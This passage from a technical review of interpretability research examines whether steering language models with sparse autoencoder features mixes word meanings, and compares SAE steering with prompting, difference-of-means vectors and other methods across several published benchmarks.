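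The table gives their results for three public SAEs.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same meaning that share a top feature | 94% | 72% | 74% |
| Pairs with different meanings that share a top feature | 62% | 68% | 70% |

In Pythia and Gemma, the meaning of the word made almost no difference to the top feature. These SAEs may still represent meaning, since the strongest feature on "space" could represent the word while several weaker ones represent outer space. But the result matters to a researcher who chooses a steering feature by looking for the most active one, as Templeton and colleagues did for the bridge.

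Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 and compared designs by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. ReLU scored highest, followed by JumpReLU and Top-K. (One appendix caption puts JumpReLU first, but the tables put ReLU first at both layers they compared.) F1 gives no direct credit for telling different meanings apart. An SAE with the same top feature in every pair would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.667. The published recall and F1 for layer 4 can be used to calculate how often each design separated different meanings.

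| Design | F1 | Same meaning, same top feature | Different meanings, different top features (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 90% | 53% |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.001 | 0.667 | Nearly 100% | About 1% |
| Top-K, K = 384 | 0.655 | 62% | 73% |

JumpReLU thus did no better than an SAE that ignores meaning. Top-K separated different meanings more often than ReLU, but it also separated many uses with the same meaning. ReLU's lead was clearer at layer 6, where it separated a calculated 65% of different meanings, compared with 34% for Top-K.

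The ranking may not apply to the SAEs people usually steer with. The ReLU SAE had 531 active features and the JumpReLU SAEs had more than 700, in a model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Public SAEs for the same model often have fewer than 50 active features.

The effect of dictionary size agrees well with Ait Hou and Hwa's result. Accuracy at layer 4 rose from 60% with about 6,000 features to 66% with about 25,000, and was still 66% with about 98,000. Guessing would give 50%. Enlarging a very small dictionary helped, but there was no gain over roughly the range that Ait Hou and Hwa studied.

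### Promoted words, spelling and related meanings

Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens to list the tokens that each top feature promotes, to check that the features correspond to meanings. The table shows the first five tokens for three words.

| Use of the word | Tokens promoted most by the top feature |
|---|---|
| Astronauts in outer "space" | flight, plane, shuttle, gravity, craft |
| The "space" between his teeth | Layout, occupied, spaces, vacated, space |
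| "Save" you a lot of time | Save, ulative, luc, Saving, entary |
| "Save" photographs in a drawer | eLL, Cache, TOR, Marcos, Sanctuary |
| The "ball" was emptying out (a dance) | oons, istics, oon, antine, park |
| The "ball" rolled into the pocket | handler, player, ball, wright, hand |

"Space" is the most convincing case, though "shuttle" appears in both of its lists, ranking sixth in the one for the gap between teeth. The researchers read "Cache" as a sign of saving computer data, but the sentence is about photographs in a drawer. They also read "park" as related to "ball" in the sense of a social gathering. A simpler explanation is that the feature completes longer words, since "oons", "istics" and "park" turn "ball" into "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". Steering with the dance feature could therefore produce fragments of unrelated words and nothing about dancing. The outer-space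 list may also partly reflect spelling, because "flight", "plane" and "craft" complete "spaceflight", "spaceplane" and "spacecraft".

Other SAEs have features for spelling. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), one feature active on "Bayesian" responds most strongly to "BAY", "bays", "Bays", "Bayesian" and "baie", the French word for a bay. "Bayesian" also activates a feature for technical terms such as "Jacobian" and "Dirichlet". A search for features active on "Bayesian" would return both, but a researcher who wanted the model to discuss statistics would need the second.

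Steering can also affect words that share neither a spelling nor a meaning with the target but have similar associations. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this using non-SAE vectors for pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly. The researchers added a vector only at the word being described, then asked which of two adjectives the model associated with that word. When they steered "piano" towards beautiful, the model also became likely to call it soft. They did not steer the position where the model answers, so the vector changed how the model represented the piano rather than directly raising the logit of "soft".

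Very specific features can cause a related problem, where the output is close to the intended topic but misses it. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests this is one reason a public SAE with narrow features might score poorly for steering, since a judge looking for an exact description would reject text that is only loosely related.

### The meaning behind a shared token

Although all meanings of a word share one output entry, the residual stream can still contain the intended meaning when the model chooses the token. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, trained an SAE on the entries of the output matrix instead of on activations. It rewrites the entry for "bug" as a sum of directions, each of which contributes separately to the word's logit. If z is the amount of a direction d in the entry and h is the final vector in the stream, that direction's contribution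 is

c = z (h · d)

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B gave "bug" a logit 20.4 higher than "insect", and the largest contributions to this difference came from directions for software defects. In a sentence about insects, other directions contributed more to the logit for "bug".

The researchers tested whether these contributions could identify the meaning of 20 ambiguous words in new sentences. With only eight directions per meaning, the contributions identified the correct meaning about 90% of the time in the Qwen model, compared with 41% when the researchers chose the directions using shuffled meanings and 96% with the full vector. A feature could therefore raise the score of "bug" through its software part, even though the same token appears in texts about beetles. The test measured contributions in ordinary text, so it doesn't show which meaning a steered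 model would write about.

### Training an SAE to separate meanings

A larger dictionary gives an SAE room to separate meanings, but the usual training loss gives it little reason to. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, adds a penalty that makes mixed directions costly. A small second SAE learns to rebuild each decoder direction of the main SAE from a few reusable parts. If d̂ᵢ is its reconstruction of direction dᵢ, the main SAE's loss includes the average of

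pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

A direction that mixes food and web technology is easy for the second SAE to rebuild from a food part and a web part, so p is close to 1. Training therefore moves the main SAE towards directions that are harder to rebuild.

Levinson compared the result with an ordinary SAE of the same size and looked for features that had split. The table gives four examples. The scores in brackets measure how well a judge could tell real examples from altered ones using the feature's description (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

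| Word and model | Ordinary SAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "too", GPT-2 large | Excess (0.727) | Excess (0.681); "also", as in "me too" (0.174) |
| "let", GPT-2 large | Permission, suggestion or command (0.641) | Suggestion (0.646); change of topic (0.273); permission (0.497) |
| "cookies", Gemma-2-9B | Food and web technology (0.493) | Food (0.548); web privacy (0.345); user tracking (0.541) |
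| "flash", Gemma-2-9B | Sudden event (0.602) | Sudden event (0.363); Adobe Flash (0.725) |

The labels of two ordinary features left out a meaning. One of them, the "too" feature, also fired on "me too", but its description mentioned only excess. That description still earned the highest score in the table, perhaps because a judge can recognise a real example by the word "too" alone. A feature can therefore have more than one meaning even when its label scores well.

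For all four words, the new features score lower on average than the feature they replaced. Across the whole dictionary for GPT-2 large, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of the matched features improved. The four examples are good evidence that a penalty can separate meanings, but weaker evidence that the resulting features are easier to interpret. Levinson looked for features that had split, so the examples don't show how often features split.

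The separation raised the SAE's reconstruction error by 9.3% in GPT-2 large. Running the model on the reconstruction increased its prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. A stronger penalty raised the reconstruction error by 13% to 20% and made features fire together more often, although Levinson wanted the opposite. Training of the Gemma SAEs had not fully converged, so the "cookies" and "flash" results are less certain. Levinson expects features with a single meaning to be better for steering but did not test this.

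### Features that cover too much or too little

An SAE's features need not match the categories a person would use, and mixed meanings are one example. Two effects of training, feature splitting and feature absorption, help explain the mismatch.

Features split as dictionaries grow. Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to about 98,000 features. About 65% of the features in a larger SAE were copies or finer versions of features in a smaller one, and the rest were new. The smallest SAE had one feature for weekdays, while an SAE with about 49,000 features had separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The direction of the general weekday feature was close to the average of the directions for individual days.

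A user of the small SAE therefore can't steer towards Monday alone. If the seven day directions had cosines of 0.5 with one another, their average direction would have a cosine of √((1 + 6 × 0.5)/7), or about 0.76, with each day. A push of 10 along the weekday feature would then move the stream 7.6 units along each day's direction. The large SAE's Monday feature, in contrast, is too narrow for somebody who wants to steer towards weekdays in general.

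A larger SAE does not necessarily split features by word meaning. It could divide a "cookies" feature into recipes, brands and browser settings, or it could use the extra features for unrelated topics and leave the "cookies" feature mixed. This may be why a dictionary four times as large had about the same proportion of sense-blind features.

Absorption makes a general feature fail to fire on some text that fits its meaning. Suppose an SAE has one feature for financial banks and another for what is distinctive about central banks. Their decoder directions have length one and are at right angles. On the phrase "central bank", both would fire with an activation of 1, and the sparsity penalty would be 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions could reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, which would lower the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours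 a central-bank feature that has absorbed the general meaning, and the general feature stops firing on that phrase.

Absorption causes problems for steering because the general feature covers too little and the specific one too much. Suppressing the feature for financial banks would leave the concept of central banks unaffected, and amplifying the central-bank feature would also push the model towards banking in general. Absorption can also lower an SAE's PS-Eval score, because two sentences that use a word in the same sense may have different top features.

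### Whether the wrong meaning appears in the output

These studies measure which inputs activate a feature, or which tokens a direction would promote. No published experiment seems to steer an SAE feature for a homonym and count how often each meaning appears in the model's text. The claim that steering toward one meaning also brings the other into the output is therefore an inference from word-form features, mixed directions, shared tokens and incomplete labels.

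Ait Hou and Hwa warn that sense-blind features spread the effects of steering across a word's meanings, but they tested neurons, not SAE features. They replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Replacing the activations of neurons selective for a word's second meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. For sense-blind neurons, the changes were only 0.17 and −0.07, smaller than for random neurons. This suggests that sense-blind neurons affect both meanings weakly, though adding a large vector could have a much bigger effect than removing ordinary activity.

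Their test of ROME, a method that changes a model's stored facts by editing its weights, gives the warning a little more support. When they edited the prediction for one meaning and measured how well the edit preserved the other, selectivity was 0.519 with the standard method and 0.540 when they edited only sense-selective neurons. The difference was statistically significant but small.

*Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) comes closer to steering a word's meaning. Cruz and Aji added a trained component to SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, that gives each word several vectors for different aspects of its meaning. For "article", one vector is close to words about published writing and another to legal terms. They strengthened one vector by 20% and measured whether the model gave more probability to substitutes people had suggested for the word in a given sentence.

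A vector chosen using the model's own predictions raised the probability of those substitutes in 89.8% of 5,161 cases, while a random vector raised it in about half. The average increase was about 0.1% of the original probability, too small for a reader to notice in generated text. The experiment shows that the choice of vector matters, but it doesn't measure how often a steered model writes about the wrong meaning.

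*Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) reports an experiment with image generators on ambiguous words in prompts, some of which had produced images of both meanings. The researchers edited each word's encoding towards one meaning and counted the images that showed each meaning. The proportions shifted towards the intended meaning, even though the edit used only a few handwritten sentences and left the rest of the prompt alone.

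Repeating the count on a language model could help distinguish the causes. If the "cookies" direction mixes two meanings, steering with it should add words such as "browser" even to answers that never mention cookies. If the meanings share an output token, the unintended one should appear mainly in texts that already favour it, such as the one about the boat. If the feature represents the word itself, steering should make "bank" more frequent without adding much vocabulary about money or rivers.

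## Comparisons of steering methods: what reduces side effects

Side effects count most against SAE features if another method can change a model's behaviour with fewer of them. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues used *AxBench* to compare SAE features with prompts, fine-tuning and several other kinds of steering vector on 500 concepts, and SAE features scored poorly. Researchers have since tried to choose better features, build better vectors from them, steer more gently and train SAEs differently.

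### Where SAE steering ranked

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, so every concept had a matching feature. For the other methods that learn from examples, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers containing each concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers without it. The simplest of these methods, difference of means, subtracts the average activation on the answers without the concept from the average on those with it. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which the team placed before the user's request.

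| Method | Average score (out of 2) | Win rate against SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns small edits to the activations) | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and produce the concept) | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | – |
| Weights of a trained classifier | 0.098 | 43.0% |

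Since an answer's combined score is either zero or at least 1, an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the answers steered with SAE features lacked the concept, ignored the instruction or made no sense. By the same reasoning, difference-of-means vectors failed at least 76% of the time. They scored clearly higher than SAE features at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.297 against 0.177) but only slightly higher at layer 31 of the larger one (0.158 against 0.140). The scores of both methods differed more from prompting's than from each other's.

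The benchmark measures side effects in the steered answer by grading its fluency and how well it follows the instruction. Stronger steering made answers follow the instruction less well with every kind of vector. The benchmark does not test unrelated abilities or behaviours.

*AxBench* comes close to testing homonyms in a separate part that measures how well each method detects a concept, where some texts use a related word in a different sense. The steering part has no equivalent texts, so a vector that brought in the wrong meaning of a word would score lower only if the answer also became less relevant or less fluent.

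### How much better features help

These results could be blamed on badly chosen features, and Wu and colleagues partly agree. They attribute at least some of the poor performance to the automatic labels, which they say often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

They also used data to choose a feature for each concept, picking the one whose activations best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The surveys of many features also suggest that choosing better detectors would not improve steering.

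SAE features steer better when they are chosen by their effect on the output. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, features that passed Arad and colleagues' output-score test averaged 0.546. In the original benchmark, the scores at that layer were 0.322 for difference-of-means vectors, 0.630 for ReFT-r1 and 1.075 for prompts. Good selection could therefore put SAE features ahead of difference-of-means vectors and close to ReFT-r1, but still at about half the score of prompts. This comparison is biased in favor of SAE features because it leaves out the concepts whose features failed the test.

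The Eiffel Tower experiment used a hand-picked feature, which avoided the problem of automatic selection, yet steering still scored far below a plain instruction (0.44 against 1.67). The instruction's high score is unsurprising, because it told the model to refer to the tower in every answer, which is almost exactly what the judge was checking for. But a user who wants the tower mentioned can write that same instruction. Poor selection therefore explains much of why feature steering does worse than other vectors, but much less of why it does worse than prompts.

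A small test of a commercial tool gave results in the same direction. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered an automatic method that turns a request such as "be creative" into a set of feature changes. The method generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and optimises how much to change each one. In a week-long project in January 2025, a developer compared this method with adding the same request to the prompt. The test used ten requests, 30 prompts for each and two sizes of Llama. A judge scored behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

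The prompt alone left coherence intact, while automatic steering lowered it by about 0.6 points and changed the behaviour less. Combining the two improved the behaviour score most, by about 0.4 points, but reduced coherence about as much as steering alone. In one steered story about a magical forest, the model kept inserting the word "ideas" between the other words. The tool set its own steering strengths, so it may have steered too strongly. On the larger model, having another language model choose three features from a list of ten gave better behaviour and coherence scores than the automatic method. The test measured coherence but no unrelated abilities, and the developer describes the numbers as directional.

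Neither the benchmark nor these smaller tests measure how well a prompt works when a user tries to override it. Wu and colleagues mention jailbreaks as one reason to want alternatives to prompting, but their steering test uses only ordinary requests.

### Building a vector from its measured effects

Feature selection is limited to the directions an SAE already has. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, instead measured the effects of many steering vectors on a model's text and used the results to construct new ones. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, uses the SAE mainly to measure these effects.

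One feature in Gemma-2-2B fires on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years. Like the "primary" feature that produced "school", it promotes what usually follows the word it detects.

The method has five steps:

1. Collect a varied set of steering vectors. The team used 50,000 decoder directions from a large SAE at layer 12, each scaled to length one.
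2. Find a coefficient for each vector at which the model's prediction loss rises by 0.5, so that every push does a similar amount of general damage.
3. Generate many short texts with the vector in place, feed them back through the model, and record the average activation of each feature in a smaller SAE with 16,384 features. Subtracting the averages for unsteered text gives the vector's effects, y.
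4. Fit a linear map from vectors to effects, ŷ = xM + b, where x is the steering vector. Each column of M belongs to one feature, and b is the part of the change that does not depend on the vector.
5. For a target feature j, take its column Mⱼ and subtract a correction:

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The result, scaled to length one, is the new steering vector.

Mⱼ is the direction that the map predicts will raise the target feature most for a push of a given length. It does not directly account for the other features. As an alternative, Chalnev and colleagues used a matrix operation called the pseudoinverse to solve for a vector predicted to raise the target and leave every other feature unchanged. This scored much worse, averaging 0.120 against 0.360.

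They think the simpler formula limits side effects through the coefficients in step 2. Suppose two directions both raise a wedding feature by 0.01 per unit of push. The first disturbs little else and reaches the loss limit at a coefficient of 100, while the second disturbs a great deal and reaches it at 40, so their recorded effects are 1.0 and 0.4. The map receives both vectors at length one, so it learns that the first has 2.5 times the effect. Directions that cause widespread disturbance therefore score lower, even though the formula has no term for the other features.

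The team tested the method by steering completions of "I think" towards nine topics or styles, such as weddings, anger and London. A judge rated the behaviour and coherence of the text. Each method's score is the product of these two ratings at its best coefficient, and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | SAE feature's own direction | Difference of means | SAE-Targeted Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 |
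| Gemma-2-9B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.338 |

The largest improvement was for London in the smaller model, where the score rose from 0.006 with the feature's own direction to 0.538. The lead remains without London, with averages of 0.144 and 0.338. In the larger model, the advantage over difference-of-means vectors was less consistent, as those vectors did better on four of the nine targets and about equally well on a fifth.

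Some of the gain may come from the correction in step 5 rather than from the targeting. Steering with the correction alone, which has no topic, raised the coherence score from 0.64 to 0.72. The correction may move the model away from features that become active whenever steering degrades the text. It also put a proper noun into almost every text, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may score such texts higher. The feature's own direction did not receive this correction, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the correction from that of the targeting.

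The evaluation also measured only one side effect, loss of coherence. The scores do not include how many unrelated features rose in the steered text, although the method already measures this. The examples suggest that some did. At high coefficients, the texts about London narrowed to fashion and art exhibitions. Even at the best coefficient, one of the four published examples was about the fashion scene in New York.

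While exploring an earlier Gemma model, the team looked for features related to weddings by comparing their effects and by comparing their decoder directions. Comparing effects turned up features for ceremonies, venues, in-laws and newly-weds that comparing decoder directions had missed. This was an informal search by hand, but it may help explain why screening by decoder crowding gave such uneven results.

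SAE-Targeted Steering can target only features that exist in the SAE. The SAE for the larger Gemma model had no feature specific to London, so the researchers combined its features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Feature Guided Activation Additions, which Soo and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes a combined target part of the procedure. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) describes it as combining contrasting examples with SAE-Targeted Steering by optimising over SAE features. The method should therefore suit concepts that no single feature covers. However, targeting more features does not by itself prevent changes to other features, and a feature that happens to distinguish the examples could become part of the target.

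### Suppressing part of an activation

The methods described so far add a concept to the text. The bluntest way to remove one is to set the relevant features to zero wherever they fire. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared this with gentler forms of suppression.

Their main idea is that a feature can fire for several concepts but with different typical strengths. For each feature they estimated p(x | c), which describes how common an activation of x is in texts of class c. If all classes are equally frequent, the probability that an activation of x comes from the class to be removed is

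π = p(x | c) / Σₖ p(x | k)

where the sum covers all the classes. They then replace x with (1 − π)x.

Suppose the class is sport, one of four news topics. At an activation of 10, the density is 0.06 for sport and 0.02 for the other three topics together, so π is 0.75 and the activation falls to 2.5. At an activation of 4, the densities are 0.01 and 0.04, so π is 0.2 and the activation only falls to 3.2. Full suppression would set both activations to zero, even though the activation of 4 probably came from a topic other than sport.

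The team tested the methods on five classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B. Selectivity, the first number in each cell, is the drop in accuracy on the removed class minus the average drop on the other classes, so higher is better. The second number is the rise in perplexity, where lower is better. The middle column shows AURA, an earlier method that multiplies each feature by a fixed factor regardless of its current activation.

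| Classes | Full suppression | Fixed factor per feature | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.000, 1.71 | 0.406, 0.36 | 0.302, 0.34 |
| News topics | 0.602, 4.76 | 0.577, 0.59 | 0.601, 0.23 |
| Emotions | 0.120, 5.46 | 0.336, 0.29 | 0.231, 0.08 |
| Encyclopaedia categories | 0.275, 3.89 | 0.357, 0.49 | 0.399, 0.11 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.382, 3.05 | 0.519, 0.36 | 0.507, 0.16 |

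Both partial methods caused far less general damage than full suppression. In the news row, full suppression and probability weighting had the same selectivity, but full suppression raised perplexity about 20 times as much. It also lowered the model's confidence in the other topics almost as much as its confidence in the target, so accuracy alone is a poor guide. Of the two partial methods, probability weighting consistently raised perplexity less, but the fixed factor was often more selective.

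This comparison also shows that an SAE's cleaner features are of little help if the intervention ignores how strongly they fire. The researchers applied the same methods to the model's ordinary neurons. With probability weighting, SAE features gave better selectivity than neurons, in accuracy or confidence, in 38 of 40 comparisons. With full suppression, they did so in only 19 of 40, about what chance would give.

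Selectivity is a difference, so a value of 0.3 could mean that accuracy fell by 30 points on the target and not at all on the other classes, or by 60 points on the target and 30 on the others. The tests cover neighbouring classes and general prediction, but not generated answers or unrelated abilities such as mathematics.

Outside such datasets, the method would also need better estimates of how common each concept is. If only 1% of the text were about sport, the probability at an activation of 10 in the example would be about 8%, not 75%, and the formula would suppress the feature much too strongly. The method also leaves alone activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the class average, because estimates there are unreliable. Some of the strongest signs of a concept may therefore survive.

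For a homonym, the benefit would depend on whether the feature fires more strongly for one meaning than the other. If a "bank" feature usually fires at 12 for finance and at 5 for rivers, probability weighting could suppress the finance meaning and leave the river meaning mostly intact. If the feature fires equally strongly for both, π is 0.5 for each, and both meanings lose half their activation.

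### Training an SAE with smaller weights

Another approach is to change the SAE before any steering takes place. Levinson's penalty on mixed directions separated some word meanings, but Levinson did not steer with the resulting features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests a simpler penalty and does include a steering experiment. It adds the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights to the training loss:

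L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

The steering experiment uses a Top-K SAE with K = 40, which needs no separate sparsity penalty. Training also keeps every decoder direction at length one. This makes the decoder term of the training penalty constant, so in practice that penalty acts only on the encoder.

The researchers steered Pythia-70M at layer 3 with a coefficient of 5. They drew 300 features at random from an ordinary SAE and 300 from one trained with the penalty. For each feature that had a valid description, they steered the model on three prompts. A judge compared the steered and unsteered texts, and steering counted as a success if it clearly moved the text towards the feature's description.

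| | Ordinary SAE | With the weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Usable features in the whole SAE | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Sampled features with a valid description | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering attempts | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Success rate if features without a description count as failures | 6.3% | 8.0% |

The success rate doubled, but only among features that had a description. The last row, which the paper does not report, counts the features without a description in the least favourable way, and the improvement is then small enough to be due to chance. Some of these features may have steered the model well, but nobody can judge whether a text has moved towards a concept that has no description. Chance also affects the success rates because the model samples its words at random, so two texts would differ even without steering.

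The researchers suggest that the penalty helps by removing weak or redundant directions that would otherwise interfere with steering, but they did not measure interference. The average overlap between usable decoder directions was almost the same in both SAEs (absolute cosines of 0.043 and 0.042), so the surviving features are not noticeably further apart. The researchers suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features might do just as well, but they left that comparison to future work. Because the judge ignored fluency too, the results only measure whether steering reaches its target, not its side effects.

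A clearer benefit is that usable features reappear more often across SAEs trained from different random starting points. The share that reappeared rose from below 2% to about 35%, which would make it easier for another group to repeat a steering result with its own SAE.

### A direct comparison on grid puzzles

Few head-to-head tests of steering methods include SAE features and count specific errors. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas ran one in 2026 using puzzles in which a model must write a path through a grid with walls. They steered the model toward the shortest, safest or longest path, where a safer path touches fewer walls. A program can check whether the path breaks a rule, for example by passing through a wall, which gives an exact measure of one side effect without a judge.

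They steered a different part of the model, the attention queries. In each attention head, a token's query determines which earlier tokens the head takes information from. They trained SAEs on these queries because they expected that changing them would do less damage than adding a vector to the residual stream. To steer, they averaged the SAE activations of example paths of each kind to get a prototype, then moved the current activations step by step towards the target prototype.

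The table gives the results for the safest-path target in Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Qwen: successful paths | Qwen: paths that break a rule | Llama: successful paths | Llama: paths that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with worked examples | 3.7% | 55.5% | 2.7% | 51.2% |
| Difference of means, residual stream | 4.2% | 39.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Fixed vector of SAE features, queries | 14.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
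| Step-by-step steering of queries, no SAE | 14.8% | 23.5% | 9.3% | 45.8% |
| Step-by-step steering of queries, with SAE | 15.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% | 43.0% |

Prompting came last here but first on *AxBench*, though the tasks are very different. The prompts had to fit a few worked examples into a short context, and the team had already fine-tuned each model on the puzzles. The examples may have confused a model that had learned to solve the puzzles without them.

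The last two rows isolate the effect of the SAE. It barely changed the success rate, but it lowered the share of broken rules by about three percentage points in both models. With roughly 3,000 test puzzles, that difference is unlikely to be chance. This is fairly direct evidence that steering through sparse features can modestly reduce a side effect. In Llama, however, steering with the residual-stream vector still led to fewer broken rules than the SAE method.

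The team also tested whether sparsity was responsible by replacing the SAE with an otherwise identical autoencoder whose penalty keeps activations small without forcing most of them to zero. Non-target drift, the change in distance to prototypes other than the steering target, was up to 4.9 times as large without sparsity.

That measurement concerns distances inside the autoencoder, so it does not show that the paths contained 4.9 times as many unwanted changes. Some drift is also part of the method. If cₖ is the prototype for class k, P(k) is its current share of the match and t is the target, each step moves the activations in the direction of

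c_t − Σₖ P(k) cₖ

The step therefore moves towards the target and away from the average of all the prototypes. Moving away from the "short" prototype while aiming for "safe" may be harmless or even useful. In the experiment, sparse activations changed less in these other respects, but counting broken rules is a better test of whether such changes do harm.

In another test, researchers steered feedback on student code towards six kinds of thinking, such as remembering, analysing and evaluating. Adding a penalty for moving the SAE activations far from their original values mostly kept the model close to what it would have written anyway. With the penalty, steering hit its target in 80% of cases when the target was evaluation, the model's usual style, but in at most 16% for each of the other five. Without the penalty, the average across all six rose from 18% to 25%, according to the same judge.
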